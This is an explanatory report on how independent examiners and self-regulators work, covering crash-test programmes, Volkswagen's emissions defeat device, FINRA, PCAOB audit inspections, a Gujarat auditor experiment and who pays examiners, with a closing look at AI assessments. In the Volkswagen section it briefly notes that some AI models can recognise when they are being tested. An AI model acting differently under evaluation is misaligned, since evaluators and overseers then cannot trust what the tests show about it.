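IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) lets a company crash its own car and submit the video, measurements and dummy data for IIHS to check. How much IIHS accepts depends on the company's record. An established manufacturer may submit a driver-side small-overlap test for a redesign of a car IIHS has already rated, but not for an entirely new model. A new manufacturer may submit only the passenger-side version, and only after its car has earned a good rating in IIHS's own driver-side test. IIHS runs the headlight tests and the newest frontal test itself. The policy saves money and gets ratings out sooner, but IIHS has to trust that the manufacturer crashed a normal production vehicle.

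### Euro NCAP

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) does similar work with different backers. Britain's transport department and a research laboratory launched it in 1996, and the European Union and motoring organisations joined later, according to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*. It rates cars from zero to five stars, and a car with zero stars can still be legal to sell.

Euro NCAP publishes its test procedures and raises its requirements every three years (Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*). It often wants results before a model reaches dealers, so it cannot always buy cars anonymously. It may instead pick them at random in the factory, or from a list of identification numbers that the manufacturer supplies (Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*).

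The effect of car safety ratings is less certain. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, notes that several studies have linked more stars to fewer deaths and serious injuries, but it considers the net effect hard to quantify because very little data exists on how many cars on the road have each rating. British crash data from 1996 to 2008 showed no statistically significant benefit from better ratings, but the data included only 1,259 casualties in comparable crashes, which may have been too few to detect a real effect.

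### The cars that recognised their test

A manufacturer may strengthen a car only on the side that testers check, but the steel is the same on the road as in the laboratory. Exhaust emissions, however, depend heavily on software, which can change how the car behaves from one minute to the next. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented example of a product that detected when it was being tested.

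Laboratories measured emissions by driving a car on rollers through a fixed, public pattern of speeds, so that results from different cars could be compared. In Europe, a manufacturer could choose any EU country's approval authority and use a test house that the authority accepted. One approval allowed the car to be sold throughout the EU, as a notified body's certificate does for a hip implant. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board certified cars based largely on the manufacturer's own results and repeated some of the tests in their laboratories.

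Volkswagen's software watched for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car was moving, along with the pattern of speed, running time and air pressure. When it found them, it ran the pollution controls in full. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit. A government laboratory that repeated the official test would have got the same clean result as Volkswagen, so a more independent examiner using the same method would not have helped. (Some AI models can also recognise tests, which a later section takes up.)

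Such software, called a defeat device, was illegal in both the United States and the EU. The EU's own researchers had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Yet a European Parliament inquiry later found that no EU or national authority had looked for a defeat device before September 2015.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, set out to measure emissions from diesel cars in the United States, where the limits were stricter than in Europe. It expected the cars to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who had experience measuring lorries on the road with portable equipment.

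In 2013 the team fitted its instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. On the road, the Jetta emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat at 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. The team also had the two Volkswagens tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, where both met the limit. This comparison was the crucial evidence because it showed that the cars were able to meet the limit but exceeded it on the road.

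The team did not accuse anyone of cheating in its May 2014 report. It had no access to the software, and a high reading on the road can have innocent causes, such as a faulty part or unusual driving. Volkswagen offered such explanations for more than a year. In December 2014 it announced a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. When it later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, it admitted that employees had also used a software update to make the cars better at recognising tests.

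California's regulator checked the recall by retesting repaired cars in 2015. Its engineers changed the laboratory routine, running one phase of the standard test repeatedly, and found that emissions rose as the test went on. The regulator and the EPA then told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Volkswagen, which had cars waiting to be sold, admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015. The EPA made the violation public two weeks later. Volkswagen eventually said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty in the United States.

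The research council could investigate a question that no rule required anyone to investigate, and publish the answer without a customer's permission. A laboratory working for Volkswagen would have owed the company confidentiality. The university had the equipment and was not limited to the official test. But neither could force Volkswagen to explain the results, and the company held out for sixteen months after their findings before it confessed. The California regulator had engineers who could follow up the anomaly, and it had always had the power to withhold a certificate. Without the outside measurements, it had no particular reason to use that power against Volkswagen.

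European regulators acted after the Americans had investigated. Germany's approval authority ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars in October 2015. From 2017 the EU required new models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as on rollers. Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

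## How does a private body in finance get the power to punish?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can permanently bar a stockbroker who loses a case before it from working at any American brokerage. Like the insurance institute that crash-tests cars, FINRA is a private non-profit body funded by an industry. A carmaker that does badly in the institute's tests may lose sales but stays in business, whereas federal law requires brokers to submit to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency for the securities markets, supervises FINRA. People who want a self-regulatory body for AI cite FINRA as a model more often than any other, and a later section covers their plans.

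### How membership became compulsory

New York stockbrokers were agreeing on rules among themselves by 1792, and the exchanges regulated themselves without federal involvement until 1933, according to the court opinion in *Smith v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* on FindLaw. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to the thousands of dealers who traded outside the exchanges. The young SEC had too few staff to watch them all, so the act let dealers form national associations, which had to register with the SEC. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role in self-regulation to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door.

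Dealers only ever formed one such association, the National Association of Securities Dealers, in 1939. It merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA.

Membership was voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive because members could refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities with the public. Individuals who sell securities must work for a member or otherwise be associated with one. FINRA's power to punish comes mostly from compulsory membership, because a brokerage it expels has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a company expelled from an ordinary trade association can stay in business.

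### Who pays and who decides

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. Its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports operating revenue of $1.66 billion and expenses of $1.72 billion. About 60 per cent of the revenue came from regulatory fees, which depend on things like a firm's income and trading volume. Most of the rest came from charges for services such as qualification exams, and from work for stock exchanges and other regulators. The government does not fund FINRA or choose its leaders.

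FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and does not consider them when it sets staff pay, so its employees have no direct financial reason to fine people. The organisation still benefits from the money. In 2025 FINRA put $27.7 million of fine money into better tools for examinations, investigations and discipline, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports a lingering worry that this safeguard can weaken as the public governors acquire their own conflicts of interest.

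The SEC has final authority over most of what FINRA does. FINRA must file new rules and fees with the SEC for public comment, and the SEC can change or delete any FINRA rule. The SEC also examines FINRA and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties.

### One case, from examination to appeal

Eric Smith owned most of a Michigan company, and one of its subsidiaries was a brokerage that belonged to FINRA. Smith never registered with FINRA. He maintained that he did not need to as long as he did not run the brokerage's securities business. But between 2010 and 2015 he managed three sales of bonds, wrote the documents for investors, and told the brokerage's staff to sell the bonds. The last set of documents contained false or misleading statements about the company's finances, and Smith raised $130,000 from four investors.

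A routine FINRA examination and investor complaints brought this to light. FINRA's enforcement department filed charges in August 2017, according to *Applicant Eric S. Smith Opening Brief* (Smith, 2021). A three-person panel inside FINRA heard the case; such panels can include members of the industry. The panel ruled against Smith in January 2019 and barred him from the industry for life. FINRA's internal appeal body, the National Adjudicatory Council, upheld the decision in September 2020 (Sixth Circuit, *In re Eric S. Smith*, 2024). FINRA also ordered him to repay the $130,000.

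Smith appealed to the SEC the next month, and it upheld both penalties almost four years later, in August 2024 (SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Eric S. Smith* (2024)). Smith then argued in a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, that a private body could not discipline him because he had never joined it. The court ruled against him in March 2026 because the law covers anyone who controls a member firm. It issued an amended opinion in June, and his supporters were asking for a rehearing that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mark Cuban, Legal Groups Back Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026).

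Nearly nine years passed between the charges and the amended ruling. FINRA also cannot go to court to make anybody pay. If a person ignores a penalty, the SEC has to ask a judge to enforce it. That makes being barred from the industry a stronger threat than a fine, at least for people who want to stay in the business.

### The record

FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of member firms in 2025, chosen by risk. It also worked on more than 6,500 investigations or examinations that had a specific cause, such as a complaint. It barred 187 people, suspended 235, fined offenders $77.6 million, and ordered $17.1 million in repayments to customers. FINRA rarely expels firms. It expelled one in 2025 and between one and seven in each of the previous five years, according to its *Key Statistics*.

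FINRA brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 552 the year before, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in ThinkAdvisor (2026). (FINRA's own count for 2024 is 730, because it includes minor violations and cases it handled for exchanges.) Fines rose by the law firm's figures, but only because of a $26 million fine against Robinhood. Without it, the total would have fallen by 15 per cent, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026).

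Brian Rubin, one of the law firm's partners, attributes part of the decline to a strong stock market and fewer brokers. Both explanations are plausible. Investors complain less when they are making money, but frauds are also easier to hide in a rising market. A fall in cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard. FINRA's staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025, mainly through a voluntary buyout. Its board approved $150 million in rebates to members that year.

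### Missed frauds and close ties

The most damaging criticism of FINRA concerns Bernard Madoff, whose fraud was exposed in December 2008 and cost investors many billions of dollars. Madoff's brokerage was a member, FINRA and its predecessor had examined it regularly, and Madoff himself had once sat on the predecessor's board. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reviewed this failure and another involving the Stanford Financial Group, which sold fraudulent certificates of deposit. FINRA's predecessor had received several credible warnings about Stanford years earlier, but its staff doubted that the certificates were securities they could investigate.

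FINRA defended its failure to catch Madoff by saying that he ran the fraud through his advisory business, and that it had no authority over investment advisers. This is true, and the SEC, which did have authority, also missed the fraud despite detailed warnings from an outside analyst. Still, the defence shows a weakness in a body that has power only over its members. Madoff owned two businesses, and FINRA's examiners had reason to look at only one.

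Critics also suspect that members have too much influence. The rebates and staff cuts fit that suspicion, as does FINRA's review of its rules to remove "unnecessary burdens". However, a brokerage that dislikes a strict examiner cannot take its fees to another one, as a maker of heaters or hip implants can. Executives at small brokerages have the opposite complaint, that FINRA picks on firms that lack the money to fight back (InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026)). Both complaints could be right if large members have most of the influence, although the Robinhood fine is a counterexample.

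In June 2026, an external review of FINRA's enforcement recommended changes to make it more transparent and consistent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026).

### Is FINRA part of the government?

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has spent years trying to have FINRA's powers declared unconstitutional. According to Nicholson's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Alpine's Challenge to FINRA's Authority*, FINRA accuses the firm of taking more than $54.5 million from its customers. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled in 2022. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA alleged that it was still breaking the rules and began a faster procedure that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

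In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that FINRA may not expel a brokerage through an expedited process until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision (Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*). The court relied on the private non-delegation principle, which lets Congress have a private body help a government agency only if the agency stays in charge. An expelled brokerage could go out of business before the SEC had time to reverse the decision, which would make FINRA's decision final in practice. One of the three judges would have gone much further against FINRA, but the majority did not decide the broader constitutional questions.

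FINRA changed its rules to comply, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The change protects firms that are wrongly accused, but it could also leave customers exposed for longer to a firm that did break the rules, especially if the SEC is as slow as it was with Smith.

The remaining claims went back to a lower court. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed most of them and ruled that Alpine must take its demand for a jury trial directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine had argued that FINRA's officers use government power and so must answer to the president. Howell replied that FINRA is private, and that the SEC can alter any of its rules and review its penalties. Alpine's lawyer said the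 firm would appeal (Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, urged the D.C. Circuit to rule against FINRA's hearing officers in another case (Washington Legal Foundation's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026)).

To defeat the non-delegation argument in these cases, FINRA has to show that the SEC controls it closely. But the more closely the SEC controls it, the more it resembles a branch of government, whose officers and trials must meet constitutional requirements that don't apply to private organisations. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other challenges, disputes that the SEC's control is close. He told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best", because the SEC relies on a record that FINRA compiled under procedures that give the accused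 few of the protections of a court.

The jury question may be the more serious threat. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury when it seeks fines. In Smith's case, the Sixth Circuit could not rule whether this applies to FINRA because he had not raised the point with the SEC. A majority of the judges nevertheless wrote that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). If a later court agrees, FINRA could still write rules and examine firms, but it might have to leave many fraud cases to the SEC and the courts.

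### When accountants reviewed one another

Accountants once relied on a much weaker form of self-regulation. Public companies must have an outside firm audit their accounts. From the late 1970s the big American audit firms reviewed each other's work about every three years, and no big firm ever failed a review. Their professional body ran the programme, and a Public Oversight Board, which the profession funded, oversaw it. In 2000 the profession refused to pay for special reviews the board had planned into whether auditors were independent of their clients.

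In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding large debts. A month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest peer review, conducted by its rival Deloitte. The Public Oversight Board soon voted to disband. After another Andersen client, WorldCom, turned out to have overstated its profits by billions of dollars, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act moved the inspection of audit firms to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

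Nuclear operators also review each other, with apparently better results, probably because of the institutions and incentives around the reviews. INPO has the NRC and a mutual insurer behind it, while a bad peer review had few consequences for an auditor. There were also only five big audit firms, so a harsh reviewer could expect to be reviewed by one of the others before long. Auditors also had less reason to fear each other's failures. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, the four surviving firms took over most of its clients, whereas no reactor owner gained much from Three Mile Island.

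### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but auditors do not run it. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget. Most of its funding comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokerages.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose most audits by risk and some at random, and they concentrate on difficult areas, such as how the auditor checked a company's revenue. Part I.A of the inspection report lists the most serious findings, which concern audits where the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. Such a finding means that the auditor had not done enough work to know whether the company's accounts were right, though they may still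 be correct.

The firm sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to object, after which the board may revise it. The firm can also ask the SEC to review the findings. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection, though criticisms of a firm's quality controls can stay private. Outsiders can use the published reports to compare firms, which they cannot do with INPO's grades.

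Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with Part I.A faults at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

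Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found faults in 46 per cent of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For audits of brokerages, the figure was 66 per cent in 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). Because inspectors look for risky audits, the average audit is presumably better than these figures suggest. Even so, the figures are high for a profession whose members had reviewed one another's firms for 25 years without finding any big firm inadequate.

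### Who controls the inspectors

The four largest firms, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8 per cent in 2025, down from 20 per cent a year earlier. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects instead that the board, or less probably the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds of such a drop by chance at 1 in 14,000 and notes that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The dates on the four reports span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date.

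He admits that this is speculation, and there is some evidence against it. The PCAOB's preliminary results already showed improvement in 2025, before the new board members arrived, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The Big Four's rate was also as low as 12 per cent in 2020. Nor does the calculation of chance distinguish better audits from an easier selection of audits. The drafts would settle much of the question, but the law keeps them confidential.

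Recent events at the PCAOB give Kramer's suspicion a basis. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. In July the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams. On 30 January 2026 the SEC named a retired EY partner, Demetrios Logothetis, as chairman. It also named three other new members and kept only one existing member (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). One of the members it replaced had a term running until October 2027, according to CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026).

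The SEC could do this partly because of a 2010 Supreme Court ruling. Congress had protected PCAOB board members from dismissal without good cause, but the Court struck down that protection because it left the president with too little control over the board. The ruling made the PCAOB more accountable to elected officials and much easier for a new administration to remake.

The SEC also cut the PCAOB chairman's pay by 52 per cent, the other members' pay by 42 per cent and the whole budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million for 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor's *Retired EY Partner Tapped to Lead PCAOB*). The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate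 and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a rule, adopted in 2024, that the largest firms must have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

The PCAOB's new board wants inspectors to focus on each firm's system of quality control rather than on faults in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Logothetis argues that this will show whether a firm's management and culture consistently produce good audits. The approach might catch problems that a sample of 64 audits would miss. But a firm can have excellent written procedures and still do poor work for an important client, and the old peer reviews also focused heavily on quality-control systems. If the PCAOB inspects fewer individual audits, investors will also have less of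 the evidence that now lets them compare firms.

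## Does it matter who pays the examiner?

American public companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, even after the creation of the PCAOB. Makers of heaters and hip implants also pay their certifiers. An examiner who depends on these fees may be honest but still has a reason to be lenient. Simple arithmetic shows when that reason is strong.

### The incentive to be lenient

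An examiner gains by leniency when

V > p × F

where V is the value of keeping the client, p is the chance that somebody exposes the lenient report, and F is what the examiner then loses in fines, accreditation and other customers.

Suppose a laboratory makes a profit of $40,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years, so the client's value, V, is $200,000. A strict report would drive the client away. There is a 2 per cent chance that anyone discovers a lenient report, and discovery would cost the laboratory $3 million. The expected penalty for leniency is $60,000, which is less than V, so the lenient report is more profitable. The table changes one assumption at a time, and all the numbers are invented.

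| Change | V | p × F | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| The penalty doubles | $200,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| A second laboratory rechecks one report in five | $200,000 | about $600,000 | No |
| The laboratory must give up the client after two more years | $80,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| The laboratory must give up the client after one more year | $40,000 | $60,000 | No |
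| An outsider assigns the laboratory and pays it a fixed fee | about $0 | $60,000 | No |

With a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. A laboratory worth less than that would go bankrupt first, so penalties can do only so much unless somebody also looks for bad reports. Payment by an insurer works differently from everything in the table, because an insurer that covers the product wants to know about its faults. A lenient report would therefore lose the laboratory its client.

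### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the terms for some auditors but not others (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even with these safeguards, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors and plants both told researchers that a report could cost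 as little as $200 to $300, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around $800.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers put 233 of these, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
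- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

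The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old rules, to check how honest the ordinary audits were. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit, whereas the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

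Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the fall. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but at least in Gujarat, auditors' bias fell quickly when their incentives changed.

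Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

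The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's pattern of enforcement, which was to threaten closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was under one and a half times. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only where they had reason to fear what the regulator would do.

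### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment cannot show whether it matters by itself who pays the examiner, because the researchers applied the changes as a package. They would have needed separate groups of plants for different combinations, such as random assignment without rechecks, and 473 plants were too few to divide that way.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of 2010, when the accuracy bonus began, but did not jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed that year. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a college had recently checked their work there.

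The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor who received a generous flat fee but faced no rechecks could invent the readings and keep the money, or share it with the plant. With rechecks but no random assignment, plants could still look for auditors known to be lenient.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of lower pollution is about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might start to collude with auditors over a longer period. Another limit is that pollution is relatively easy to recheck, since two people can sample the same chimney and compare numbers. The clinical evidence for a hip implant is harder to recheck, because two specialists who disagree about it may both be honest and competent.

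### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry has tried self-regulation with almost no penalties. Its trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no one for falling short in the programme's first decade.

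King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme against federal records of toxic releases from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than their peers and improved no faster than non-members. By some estimates they improved more slowly, but that result disappears when each company's record inside the programme is compared with its own record outside it. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

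King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to hide poor performance. Outsiders could not easily tell members that followed the codes from those that only signed them, so a heavy polluter could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much. They contrast this with INPO, which had the NRC's backing. In data up to 2001, members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

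The record on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Safer companies might have been keener to join, so the researchers used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected whether companies joined but should not have affected accidents directly. When they compared similar plants instead, they estimated that membership prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

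Self-interest may explain why members did better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A programme that only spreads good advice can work when companies already want to follow it.

Responsible Care also helped chemical companies by reducing the harm they suffered from one another's accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased after the programme began. This complicates the "hostages of each other" argument from the nuclear industry, because a programme that shields companies from one another's accidents may also give them less reason to police one another.

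From 2005 the association required outside certification, which many critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. A likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, not how much it polluted.

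### Factory audits

Brands often rely on private auditors to check working conditions at the overseas factories that supply them. The brand or the supplier may pay the auditor. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

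These findings are associations, not experimental results. A factory that pays for its own audit may have fewer problems to hide, and one on its second visit may have fixed what the team found on the first. But there is no obvious reason why poorly trained auditors would consistently be sent to the best factories, so the training result probably reflects problems that auditors miss.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved conditions more when the auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, and most when both were true. So an examiner's skill and manner matter as well as who pays the fee, and a harsher examiner does not always get better results.

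### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. They once sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 they began charging the companies and banks that issued the debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few banks gave the agencies a lot of profitable work rating bundles of mortgages. A bank could approach several agencies and choose the most favourable rating. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

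The agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so payment was not the only possible cause. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help separate error from bias. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia found that an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

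Defenders of issuer payment reply that reputation keeps agencies honest. A rating is worth buying only if investors trust it, so an agency with thousands of clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. F in the inequality is then the value of the agency's whole business. This argument is reasonably good for ordinary company bonds, where each issuer is a small customer and investors soon notice if highly rated companies go bankrupt.

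The reputation argument is much weaker for the mortgage securities. The agencies depended heavily on a few banks, which raised V, and bad ratings could go unnoticed for years while house prices rose, which lowered p. F was also smaller than the argument assumes, because the main agencies made similar mistakes together and investors had no obviously better one to turn to. The same three still dominate the market. Reputation has some value to examiners, and even in Gujarat there is some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, but it wasn't enough to stop widespread false reporting.

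### What each remedy costs

**Random assignment** stops companies from choosing a lenient examiner, but it may give a company an examiner who specializes in the wrong field. Assigned examiners also don't have to compete for work, so they may become slow or careless unless somebody checks their results.

When a common fund pays examiners, their fee no longer depends on their findings, but somebody has to set it. If the fee is too low, examiners cut corners, and if it is too high, the fund wastes money. In Gujarat the fund paid nearly twice what plants had been paying, though much of the difference covered the cost of actually doing the measurements. A weaker safeguard is to make clients pay in advance. UL did this a century ago, and New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to it in 2008. The client then can't withhold the fee over a bad result, but it can still hire a different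 examiner next time.

**Rechecks** cost roughly in proportion to how many examinations the second examiner repeats. They require enough competent examiners to do the work twice and a standard clear enough to show which examiner was wrong. Where those exist, rechecks are probably the best value of these remedies, because when a bad report has very little chance of being discovered, a modest number of rechecks can make discovery many times more likely. They would have been useful against PIP, whose certifier never examined an implant.

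**Rotation** limits how long an examiner can profit from one client and brings a new perspective, which the factory audits suggest is useful. But each new examiner must learn the client's business, which is expensive for a bank or a nuclear plant. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002, but it did not become law. Rotation does little on its own if the next client also wants a lenient auditor. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings.

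**Payment by insurers** has worked well for crash tests and seems to help in nuclear power. But insurers care about the losses they cover, and they may ignore a harm nobody can sue over, exclude a risk they cannot price, or cap their coverage far below the damage a catastrophe would do.

Public levies can pay for examiners whom no company can dismiss, as fees do for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. But levies usually need legislation, and they make examiners dependent on politicians instead of clients, as the recent upheaval at the PCAOB shows.

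Brundage and colleagues consider most of these options for AI, where philanthropy and developers currently pay for most outside assessment. They suggest funding from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or some mixture. They argue that even a small levy could pay for many more assessments. They don't yet recommend any of these options, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies. Payment by customers is particularly difficult because each customer would rather let another pay and then read the report.

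The September 2026 White House accord with AI companies calls for outside assessments but does not define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Her company sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real if AI companies may choose any assessor they like.

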